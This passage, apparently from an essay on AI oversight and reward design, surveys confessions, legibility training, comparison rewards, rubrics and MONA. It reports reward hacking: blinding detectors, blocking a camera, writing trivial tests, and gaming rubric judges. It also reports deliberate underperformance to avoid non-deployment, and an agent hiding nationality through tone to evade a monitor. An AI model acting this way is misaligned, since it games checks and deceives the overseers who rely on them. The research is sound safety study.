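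A separate model that only writes explanations would not be rewarded for the action's score, but it might lack information that the agent has. If it sees only the finished story, it has to search the same library as the overseer. To do better, it would need access to the agent's internal computation and a way to interpret it.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured this disadvantage in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained several models to describe what activates particular internal signals in Llama-3.1-8B, and scored each description by how well it predicted the signal's activity, with 100 for a perfect match. On signals recorded while the model read ordinary text, Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.7 when describing its own signals. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 12.6, or 33.8 after extra training to match up the two models' internal representations. But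 Llama-3-8B, a close relative of Llama-3.1-8B, scored 49.3. Much of the advantage of self-explanation therefore seems to come from similar internals, which a separate explainer could also have.

Describing a signal does not fully explain why a model acted as it did. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, judge an explanation by whether it helps a reader predict what the model would do if the prompt were different, which is one way to measure Info. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. A reader who knew that the original names had misled the model could have predicted this change.

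Karvonen and colleagues then trained two models to predict how such edits would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Each model's behaviour was predicted as well by the other model as by itself. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own behaviour helped readers predict it more than explanations from other models did, even stronger ones. In the first experiment, the other model had trained on the same data about the target as the target itself had, which may have made up for its lack of inside access.

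Other results from Karvonen and colleagues are discouraging for both kinds of explainer. Three tools that read a model's internal activations did not help a reader predict the model's behaviour. The team also trained models to write open-ended explanations, which helped weak readers but misled strong ones because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. A designer who estimated Info by asking a weak overseer whether an explanation had been useful might not notice these errors.

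### Paying only for new information

In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders proposes that the overseer learn across episodes. The overseer scores each action before reading the agent's explanation of it, but remembers all earlier explanations. The agent then earns a bonus only for explanations that tell the overseer something it could not have worked out from what it already knew.

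In the story example, suppose the bonus for a new disclosure is 0.3. The first time the agent copies an obscure book, it gets 0.8 for the story and 0.3 for naming the book, for a total of 1.1. If it copies the book again, the overseer recognises the story and scores it 0.3, with no bonus. Writing an original story, which earns 0.7, is now the better choice. Explaining never lowers the agent's reward within an episode, and because training treats each episode separately, the agent has no reason to keep a trick secret for later.

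For this to work, an explanation has to cover a whole class of actions. Naming one book does not help the overseer recognise the next, and an agent with a large library could collect the bonus many times. An explanation of how the agent retrieves memorised text would be more useful, because the overseer could look for signs of the same process in later episodes. Saunders concedes that the method does not help with deceptive actions that have no such general explanation.

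Saunders also expects the agent to be harder to train, since the scheme rewards each kind of explanation only once. And an agent may learn to deceive the overseer some time before it learns to explain the deception, and in the meantime nobody could tell that anything was wrong. Even when the scheme works, it rewards the agent for carrying out each new deception once. That may be tolerable for a plagiarised story but not for an action that does irreversible damage.

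### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how the company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" after answering a user. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score does not affect the reward for the main answer.

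In Christiano's version, the overseer reads the explanation before scoring the action. Under OpenAI's method, a model that cheats and admits it keeps the reward for cheating and earns another for the admission. This removes a reason to hide the cheating but doesn't discourage the cheating itself. If developers lowered the main reward whenever the model confessed, the model would again have a reason to hide its cheating. OpenAI therefore presents confessions as a tool for monitoring and diagnosis.

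The judge model that scores confessions can make mistakes too. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty may still be the easiest way to earn a reward from it. In their example, a model facing a hard programming task has a 10% chance of solving it properly but a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so cheating is its best strategy. A false confession might also succeed 50% of the time, but an honest one only has to show how the trick worked. If the judge accepts that more than half the time, confessing honestly is the better strategy.

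OpenAI tested this argument with a deliberately weak judge. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. As training went on, the judge caught fewer failed answers. The same judge scored the confessions, yet the model came to admit nearly 100% of its failures.

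On a wider set of tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases on average. The share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed is a different figure, which also depends on how often the model misbehaved. If it had misbehaved in 22% of cases, a fifth of its misbehaviour would have gone unconfessed.

Almost all of the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made a mistake. Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, the main change was that it more often said plainly that it had failed an objective instead of saying it was unsure. This could reflect greater thoroughness as much as greater honesty. The tests tempted the model to misbehave in its answers,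 but it is less clear that they tempted it to lie in its confessions. A better test of honesty would start with a model that lies when asked to confess.

On one test, confessions seemed to get worse with training. The model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, and it sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. Most of the apparent failures were borderline cases in which it admitted that the answers were wrong but did not explicitly say that it was trying to stay below the threshold. An overseer who read such a confession would not learn why the model had given wrong answers.

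Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may answer the form's questions honestly but never mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about. The reasoning a model writes before it answers is less constrained and may reveal more, but rewarding the model for how that reasoning looks could teach it to hide its real reasons.

Training a model to confess also changes the weights that produce its ordinary answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting an honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers switch off while the main model is answering. They can then train the reporter to flag possible misbehaviour as readily as they like without affecting the main model's work. Christiano's worry remains, because training the main model could still favour behaviour that the reporter cannot explain.

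Some models also confess to traits they were not trained to have. *Did you lie?* (2026) found that Llama-3.3-70B admitted to four such traits, including self-promotion, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Rewarding admissions without checking them could make these confessions more common.

Models are also poor at predicting their own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found a correlation of just 0.04 between what models said they would do, given only a description of a situation, and what they actually did. The models also understated their harmful behaviour. Confessing is easier than predicting because the model can look back at what it has just done, so the low correlation is stronger evidence against trusting a model's predictions than against trusting its confessions.

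### Answers that a weaker reader can check

An overseer may not need to know how the agent reached an answer if the agent can explain the answer so that any mistake is easy to find. Researchers call this property legibility. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that rewarding a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems eventually made its solutions largely unintelligible.

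Their remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then earns reward for convincing the verifier, sometimes of a correct solution (the "helpful" role) and sometimes of an incorrect one (the "sneaky" role). The verifier retrains with the new solutions included, and the cycle repeats. Over successive rounds, people who had 45 seconds to check each solution became more accurate on the helpful ones and less accurate on the sneaky ones, although the sneaky result came from a pilot study with design flaws.

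The game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers with poor legibility. This suggests an overseer can be too far behind the agent for the method to work, though Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause. The method also needs known correct answers during training, which a less capable overseer may not have.

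Legibility lowered accuracy. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the legible model's accuracy at 60%, against 80% for a model trained only to be correct. They split the work between a solver, trained only to get answers right, and a translator, which rewrites the solver's solutions so that a weaker model can check them. The translator must keep the solver's answer, and it loses reward for making a wrong answer look convincing.

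In Kim and Lee's test, the solver got 57.0% of problems right and the translated solutions got 56.9% right, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained in a similar way to the 2024 method. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. A translation also does not have to follow the solver's own reasoning, since it only has to reach the same answer. It may help an overseer check a mathematical result, but it would not reveal that a story was copied.

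Models that have not had this kind of training vary widely in how useful their reasoning is to weaker readers. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models. They gave weaker models progressively longer portions of each piece and recorded how often these models answered correctly. The most accurate of the 12, GPT-OSS-120B, came 11th for usefulness to weaker models. Across all 12, the correlation between accuracy and usefulness was −0.39. But Kimi-K2-Thinking came third for accuracy and first for usefulness, so the trade-off was far from strict.

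A mechanical checker can check part of the agent's explanation for the overseer. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) trains language models to turn their reasoning into explicit assumptions and claims for an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all be true at once. Training made the models more reliable at this translation, including for proofs by contradiction. The solver can confirm that a conclusion follows from the stated assumptions, but the overseer still has to judge whether those assumptions fit the problem.

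## Scores, comparisons and decisions of unequal importance

After reading the agent's explanation, an overseer still has to choose a reward. Christiano thought people had no hope of giving consistent numerical values to outcomes. At best, they would be right about obvious cases, and their other judgements would be a noisy guide to what they want. He therefore asked whether overseers should compare actions instead of scoring them one by one, and how training should treat decisions that matter much more than others.

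### Noise in absolute scores

In Christiano's example, an overseer judges how a cup of coffee will affect Alice's life by estimating how happy she will be in a year if she drinks it and if she doesn't, then taking the difference. Suppose that happiness runs from 0 to 100, the coffee adds 0.1 points, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5. The error in the difference then has a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1, which is 71 times the effect of the coffee. The better option gets the higher estimate only 50.6% of the time.

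The agent cannot foresee these errors, so they don't mislead it on average, but they make learning very slow. The overseer would need about 20,000 pairs of estimates to reduce the standard error to half the effect of the coffee. Repeating the estimates would not remove a bias.

An overseer who judges only what the coffee changes can ignore Alice's job and health, which are the same either way. If the error in that judgement has a standard deviation of 0.1, the overseer is right 84% of the time. Christiano hoped that errors in comparisons would generally depend on how much two actions differ rather than on how good each one is. Comparing the actions directly helps less when their separate scores share an error, such as a wrong belief about Alice's job, because subtracting one score from the other cancels it.

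In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) tested this on two language models that judged descriptions of a simulated moon landing. When the judges scored each description from 0 to 10, the scores put pairs in the right order 57.1% and 55.3% of the time, counting ties as half right. When they compared two descriptions directly, they were right 65.2% and 66.0% of the time. About half of the scored pairs were ties, partly because the stronger judge gave 731 of the 2,046 descriptions a 9. But every method was close to chance on nearly equal pairs, so comparing descriptions directly did not help with differences as slight as the coffee's.

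Ties are a particular problem for Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common way of training language models. The model writes several answers to one prompt, and each answer's reward r becomes an "advantage", (r − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely. If a judge gives every answer a 9, r − μ is zero for all of them and the model learns nothing from the group.

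### The comparison game

Christiano proposed that the overseer supply a comparison, C(a, a′), which is positive if action a is better than a′ and larger if the difference matters more. It must be antisymmetric, meaning C(a, a′) = −C(a′, a). For an overseer with perfectly consistent values, C(a, a′) is U(a) − U(a′).

Training then becomes a game between two agents. One proposes a, the other proposes a′, and they receive C(a, a′) and C(a′, a). The game is zero-sum because one agent's gain is the other's loss. At equilibrium, neither agent can gain by changing how it chooses. Both are in the same position, so each gets 0 on average, and no alternative b can beat the equilibrium policy:

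E[C(a, b)] ≥ 0 for every b, where a is drawn from the equilibrium policy.

Informally, Christiano's guarantee is that the agent won't do anything unambiguously worse than another option it could think of. If the overseer's preferences are consistent, the agent picks the best action available, but the guarantee also holds when those preferences are circular.

Three reviewers can produce such a cycle if they rank three drafts of a letter as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) explains that no reward function can represent a cycle, because A would need a higher reward than B, B than C, and C than A.

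The game can still handle it. Suppose the team prefers A to B by 1 point, B to C by 2 and C to A by 3, and prefers each of them to a careless draft, D, by 1. Each row of the table compares one draft with the others.

| Proposal | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +1 | −3 | +1 |
| B | −1 | 0 | +2 | +1 |
| C | +3 | −2 | 0 | +1 |
| D | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
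| Equilibrium mixture | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

At equilibrium, each agent proposes A a third of the time, B half the time and C a sixth of the time. Against A, this mixture averages ½ × (−1) + ⅙ × 3 = 0. The agents never propose D, so the user gets one of the three better drafts at random, but whichever one it is, the team would have preferred another.

Another approach is to repair the cycle. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, ask a judge about each pair several times and look for the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. If the points in the table were votes, this method would rank the drafts B, C, A. The agent would then always choose B, which is more predictable but ignores the team's preference for A over B.

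Language-model judges often have cyclic preferences. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo's preferences generally became more cyclic as the models it was comparing got closer in quality, and that GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, had more cyclic preferences than GPT-4-Turbo. A less capable overseer may therefore need the game's guarantee more. *Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that judging one checklist item at a time reduced cycles but did not eliminate them.

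The game also requires the overseer to compare two actions, but the agent can often carry out only one. Once Alice has drunk the coffee, the overseer has to guess how she would have felt without it, and this guess adds noise.

### Comparing answers in practice

Developers now use comparisons as rewards for tasks with no mechanical check. Wang and colleagues trained two reward models on the same preference data, one to score answers and the other to compare them. The comparing model ranked answers much better, but it lost most of this advantage when the team used its confidence in each verdict as a score. The team then rewarded each answer according to how many others in its group it beat. This raised the trained model's result on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat replies, from 35.8% to 41.3%.

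In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write research reports. After one pass through the training data, comparing every pair of reports gave a test score of 46.25, against 42.79 for the best method that scored reports separately. After a second pass, the two approaches scored about the same, at 50.57 and 50.71. Knockout tournaments did better, reaching 55.09, but other tournament settings scored as low as 46.04. The same model judged the reports in training and in the test, so some of the gains may not hold under a different judge.

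Scoring eight answers takes eight judgments, but comparing every pair takes 28. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that training with comparisons took about six times as long as training with scores. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) explores a version that needs less computation because it compares each answer only with one chosen at random from the group.

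*RankBuffer* (2026) reduces the amount of judge text by keeping a ranked list of earlier answers to each prompt. The judge places every new answer on the list, then compares new answers with each other only if they land in the same gap. The method almost matched the best one that compared new answers with each other, using less than half as much judge text. It also beat the best method that scored answers separately by an average of 3.83 points across four tests, although here too the same model judged both training and tests.

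Comparisons within a group cannot show whether the agent is improving. If it writes eight bad reports, one of them still wins, and the average win rate is always one half. Yang and colleagues therefore relied on separate tests to measure progress.

A judge may also be good at the comparisons its designers have in mind but bad at those that arise in training. Yu wanted a simulated lander to come down on the left half of its pad, which the simulator's own reward did not require. Before training, the judge picked the left landing in 98% of left-right pairs. But almost every early attempt was a crash, and the judge's descriptions left out the lander's speed and whether its legs had touched the ground. In all five runs, the lander never learned to avoid crashing.

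When Yu added the missing details, the lander finished on the left in 99% of the attempts that did not crash. But it landed successfully in only 27% of all attempts, compared with 92% when the comparisons came from the true objective. The judge's accuracy was still close to chance when it compared crashes of similar severity.

A plain verdict of "better" or "worse" also discards the size of the difference. In Yu's example, a safe action always earns 0, while a risky one earns 1 with 90% probability and loses 20 otherwise. The risky action wins nine comparisons out of ten, so training on wins favours it, even though it earns −1.1 on average. GRPO made the same mistake in all 20 of Yu's runs despite receiving the numerical rewards, which Yu links to the way GRPO divides rewards by each group's standard deviation.

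### A yardstick for strength of preference

Christiano's C(a, a′) avoids this problem by recording how much better one action is than another, which requires a unit. The choice of unit matters when the agent is uncertain about the overseer's values, as it usually is, because the unit affects how much weight each possible set of values gets. If the agent knew the overseer's values exactly, changing the unit would only multiply every comparison by the same number.

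A simple way for the overseer to compare two actions is to ask how many dollars in the user's bank account would make the user indifferent between them. Since extra money matters less to someone who already has a lot, Christiano suggested asking, more precisely, what chance of getting the better action is worth as much as one dollar. If the answer is 1%, the comparison is 1/0.01 = 100.

This yardstick fails if dollars might be worthless to the overseer. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that the overseer would pay $10, or give up 10 minutes, to get plan a instead of plan a′. There is a 1% chance that the overseer cares almost nothing for money and would give up $5,000, or 10 minutes, to get a′ instead. In dollars, the average comparison is

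0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 5,000 = −40.1.

The agent chooses a′ because of a 1% possibility, even though the overseer would give up no more time for a′ than for a. The lower the possible value of money, the more that 1% possibility dominates the decision.

Christiano's remedy is to measure value in a basket of goods whose total value is unlikely to collapse, such as a minute of the user's time plus 0.1% of a day's income. In the likely case, a dollar is worth a minute, so a basket of one minute and one dollar is worth two minutes, and plan a is better by 5 baskets. In the unlikely case, the basket is worth little more than its minute, and a′ is better by about 10 baskets. On average, a is better by about 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 10 = 4.85 baskets, so the agent chooses a.

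A basket makes such failures less likely but doesn't settle which yardstick is right. Any yardstick gives extra weight to possible overseers who care little about that yardstick and a lot about other things. If one agent serves many people, the choice of yardstick also affects whose interests count for more, for example by determining whose accents a speech system learns best. Christiano hoped that most reasonable yardsticks would lead to similar behaviour, and thought designers should look carefully at any case where they did not.

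### Decisions worth a cent or ten thousand dollars

Even with a stable unit, stakes can vary enormously. A user might pay 1 cent to change one decision and $10,000 to change another. If both kinds were equally common, training could practically ignore the small ones. But if there are a million one-cent decisions for every $10,000 decision, each kind is worth $10,000 in total, so the agent needs to be good at both.

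If training sampled decisions at their natural frequency, a run of 10,000 episodes would have only about a 1% chance of including a large decision. If one appeared, its reward would be a million times larger than the others and could overwhelm everything the agent had learned.

Christiano's solution is importance sampling, in which the agent trains on high-stakes decisions more often than they naturally occur and their rewards are scaled down to compensate. Each decision's reward is multiplied by p/q, where p is its natural frequency and q is its frequency in training. The table shows the result if each kind of decision makes up half of training.

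| | One-cent decisions | $10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural frequency, p | about 1 | about 0.000001 |
| Frequency in training, q | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight, p/q | 2 | 0.000002 |
| Weighted stakes | 2 cents | 2 cents |
| Contribution to the average, q × weighted stakes | 1 cent | 1 cent |

Each kind contributes 1 cent to the average, as it would at its natural frequency, but the agent now practises both kinds and never receives a very large reward.

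GRPO equalises the rewards too, because it divides each group's rewards by their own standard deviation. A group of answers that differ by a cent can receive the same advantages as a group that differ by $10,000. But GRPO doesn't correct for how often each kind of decision is sampled. If designers sampled decisions at their natural rate, the one-cent decisions would have about a million times as much influence on training as the $10,000 ones, though the two kinds matter equally in total.

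Importance sampling requires designers to recognise high-stakes decisions before training on them. They also need enough varied examples, since showing the agent the same one repeatedly is a poor substitute. What the agent learns from small decisions may carry over to large ones, and simulations can supply more cases, but neither is sufficient for rare disasters, which need separate precautions.

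### Hints and replacements

Some rewards are hard to learn from because almost every attempt earns nothing. If an agent is rewarded for useful emails but starts by writing random strings, practically none of them will earn a reward. Designers often add a proxy, such as partial credit for complete sentences, to lead the agent towards better attempts.

Christiano thought that designers should treat a proxy like this as a hint and phase it out. Write R for the real reward, H for the hint and α for the hint's weight. Training maximises

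(1 − α)R + αH,

with α falling to 0 as the agent improves. Suppose that R is 1 if an email answers the recipient's question and 0 otherwise, while H measures how polished it is. A polished email that answers nothing has R = 0 and H = 1, and a blunt but correct one has R = 1 and H = 0.6. At α = 0.8, the polished email earns 0.8 and the blunt one 0.68. The blunt email comes out ahead only when α drops below about 0.71. If the designers left α at 0.8, they would have changed the task from answering questions to writing polished emails.

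Demonstrations of good behaviour can also serve as hints. The real reward may take too many resources to compute for every episode. In such cases, Christiano hoped to keep it as the goal by evaluating only some episodes and using easier-to-compute proxies to help the agent learn from them.

### Scoring by written rubrics

A rubric is a checklist of what makes an answer good. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), language models wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, and a judge model decided which of them an answer met. One version of the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. Suppose a rubric has two essential criteria and one of each other kind, for a total weight of 3.9. An answer that meets one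 essential criterion and the important one, and avoids the pitfall, earns 2.6/3.9, or about 0.67.

The best version had the judge read the rubric and give one overall rating. Compared with plain scoring from 1 to 10, it improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. A generic checklist for every question did worse than rubrics specific to each question. Rubrics helped small judges the most in telling better answers from worse ones, which is encouraging for overseers who are less capable than the agent.

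But whoever writes the rubric has to know what belongs in it. In another HealthBench experiment, plain scoring gave a result of 23.9%. Rubrics written without a good reference answer raised this to 32.0%, and rubrics written with one raised it to 35.9%, about the same as rubrics written by people (34.8%).

HealthBench also grades answers by rubric, so it may miss faults that rubrics tend to miss. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such faults by training a model on medical rubrics with a strong judge. Three leading language models then compared the trained model's answers with those of the original model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they were not.

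On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers improved by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. This is probably because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. It is easier to list the facts an answer should mention than all the ways it could be wrong or long-winded. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this explanation by changing the balance of the rubrics, and the evaluators without a rubric were language models with their own biases.

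Other researchers have tried to make rubrics harder to game. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks for gaming by comparing the training judge's grades with those of a stronger judge. A growing gap suggests that the agent is learning to game the training judge, because a fixed bias in either judge would not make one set of grades rise while the other fell. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes the dropout method, which leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, and proposes repairing faulty rubrics before training begins. Dropout makes any one criterion less rewarding to exploit, but it can't penalise an error that no criterion mentions.

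Rubrics can also be combined with other rewards. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes research in which rubrics for open-ended questions and mechanical checks for closed ones worked better together than either did alone. Zhang and colleagues had a judge compare answers on each checklist item, then trained the model on the item where it was weakest. This stops a model from making up for a serious weakness with easy points elsewhere, provided the checklist covers that weakness. On Arena-Hard, a test of difficult chat requests, their model scored 49.2, against 42.5 for one trained on a weighted total of the items and 42.4 for the original model. Liu and colleagues found that agents could learn to exploit judges, whether the judges scored answers, compared them or used a rubric.

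## Rewarding what the overseer foresees or what is later observed

Overseers who have settled on scores, comparisons or rubrics still have to decide when to judge an action. They can reward it based on a forecast of how well it will turn out, and researchers call this kind of reward "approval". Or they can wait and reward the measured outcome. Similarly, a manager can promote someone for a promising business plan or pay them a bonus based on next year's profits.

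### Why a forecast has to enter the reward

Many outcomes are observed too late to use in training. In one of Christiano's examples, a user cares only about human happiness but wants an agent to advance basic science, because the research may one day improve cancer treatment. If each reward took 40 years to arrive, a thousand rounds of training would take 40,000 years, no matter how many copies of the agent worked in parallel.

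Designers therefore have to reward something they can observe sooner, based on what they think it will lead to. Even rewarding next year's profit relies partly on a forecast if the company's owners care about the next 40 years. Christiano concluded that the overseer has to predict an action's long-term consequences as well as judge how good they would be.

This makes the agent's reward depend on the overseer's foresight. If the overseer wrongly thinks a line of research is a dead end, the agent will get less reward for pursuing it, even if the agent knows better. Christiano accepted this limitation because he saw no alternative, and hoped to make the overseer more far-sighted.

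### Approval-directed agents

In 2014, Christiano described an agent that estimates how highly the overseer would rate each action if the overseer thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. He called this an approval-directed agent, in contrast to a goal-directed agent, which chooses whatever action it expects to bring about some result.

A goal-directed chess program plays the move most likely to win, while an approval-directed one plays the move its overseer would rate highest. The approval-directed program therefore never plays a brilliant move that its overseer would mistake for a blunder. It plays only moves that look good to both of them, so the weaker of the two limits how well it plays.

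In return, Christiano expected design mistakes to do less damage. An apathetic overseer who barely reads the agent's proposals would get a half-hearted agent, but probably not one that worked hard towards the wrong goal and hid it. An approval-directed agent would also accept a correction to its design if the overseer approved.

The ratings still have to reflect how good or bad each outcome is. Suppose the agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer gives the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so the agent drives across. If the overseer instead gives a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.995 and a collapse 0, the agent takes the detour, because driving across still has an expected rating of 0.99.

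### Appearing safe and being safe

The network-defence example from Christiano's exchange with Dai shows how each kind of reward can fail. Suppose someone attacks the network every night. The outcome reward is 1 if a detector reports no break-in and 0 otherwise. The approval reward is the overseer's advance estimate of the chance that the network will be safe.

| Configuration | Attacks stopped | Average outcome reward | Approval |
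|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar security rules | 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Odd setting that blocks attacks | 99% | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Odd setting that blinds the detector | 0% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Training on outcomes favours blinding the detector, which makes the network look safe while leaving it exposed. Christiano pointed out that this can also happen with other goals. For example, an agent rewarded for acquiring resources might convince its user that they have resources when they have none.

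Training on approval favours the familiar rules. The overseer cannot tell the two odd settings apart, so the agent gains nothing from blinding the detector, but the user loses the best protection available. The result is the same as if the overseer refused whatever they did not understand.

### Scoring after the first results

The overseer could also let the agent act, look at the short-term results and then forecast the rest. Christiano noted that designers can give the overseer any data they could otherwise use in training. The overseer can then weigh the data against everything else they know, which a fixed reward formula cannot do.

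But the agent can influence those early results. Suppose the overseer watches the network for a week and approves any configuration that produces no alarms. The familiar rules produce no alarms that week 48% of the time (0.9⁷), and the odd setting that blocks attacks produces none 93% of the time (0.99⁷). The setting that blinds the detector never produces an alarm, so it again earns the most reward.

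An overseer who thought to check the detector would not be fooled. Waiting to see results before rewarding the agent is therefore safest when the overseer can work out what else might have produced them, which becomes harder as the agent becomes more capable.

### How MONA trains an agent

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) turns the case for approval into a training method. It combines "myopic optimization", which trains each action only on its immediate reward, with "non-myopic approval", in which the overseer considers an action's later consequences when rewarding it.

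The MONA paper distinguishes two kinds of reward hacking. In the single-step kind, one bad action earns a high reward. In the multi-step kind, the agent needs at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone, such as disabling a sensor and later exploiting its absence. MONA is meant to prevent only the multi-step kind.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the action at step i on the sum of its own reward and all later ones in the episode:

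rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T

where T is the last step. Designers may give later rewards less weight. MONA trains the same action only on

rᴵᵢ + rᴬᵢ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. In practice, the designers cut each recorded episode into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward and run a standard training algorithm on the pieces.

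Suppose that tampering with a sensor loses the agent 0.2 points of approval now but adds 1 point to a later reward. Under ordinary training, tampering gains the agent 0.8 points, so it becomes more likely. Under MONA, the later point does not count towards the decision to tamper, so tampering only loses the agent 0.2 points. The overseer only has to see the action as slightly less useful than the alternatives, even if they don't recognise it as an attack.

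Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this claim using causal diagrams. When a MONA agent chooses an action, it has an incentive to influence its current state and reward but not any later ones. It can still gain by making its current action look better to the overseer than it is.

### Testing MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the two that used language models, both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

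The first environment was a set of short programming problems. The agent, Gemini 1.5 Flash, first wrote ten tests for each problem, and another model rated whether the tests were valid and correct. The agent then wrote a program and earned reward for the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. The team told the agent to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to show much improvement.

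After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the agent was repeating one trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, then submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, MONA earned less measured reward but wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

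In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) asked Lindner, one of MONA's developers, why the MONA agent did not write trivial tests too, since they were also correct. Lindner thought the rating model probably rated thorough tests slightly higher, although its instructions were to check correctness. The team never tried rewarding correctness alone. MONA removed the extra reward for trivial tests, but the agent still needed some other incentive to write good ones.

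MONA also does not stop the agent from writing a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, because doing so takes only one step. The team relied on the length penalty to discourage this.

In the second environment, the agent summarised invented loan applications and then accepted or rejected each one after reading only its own summary. A monitor penalised summaries that referred to the applicant's nationality. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most

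0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The ordinarily trained agent scored well above that, even though the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. This agent had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for English applicants than for Welsh ones. Changing only the nationality on each application sharply lowered its score but left the MONA agent's about the same.

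In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the agent still conveyed it through tone. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began, so the monitor may not have taught the agent to hide its reasoning.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a simulation on a four-by-four grid. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for every move. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent is meant to push in only one. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in both boxes and earn 2 points, but the designers' true score for this is 0.

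Here the researchers could vary how many steps ahead the agent optimised. With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, it pushed in a single box as intended. With longer horizons, it increasingly learned to block the camera. When the approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to finish the task, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without reward hacking.

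The team also trained neural networks in this environment. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, analysed the data they released and found that the ordinary agent hacked its reward 91.5% of the time. The MONA agent never did, and it completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time. The analysis confirms the published comparison but is not an independent repeat of the training.

In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues began MONA training with an agent that always blocked the camera, and the agent learned to stop. So MONA must change which behaviour training reinforces, not just which behaviour the agent tries. But the approval in Camera Dropbox came from a program that already contained the correct way to do the task, and few overseers of a more capable agent would know the correct way in advance.

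The team tried a fourth environment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents experimented with this but never settled on it, so there was no reward hacking for MONA to prevent.

### Where the approval comes from

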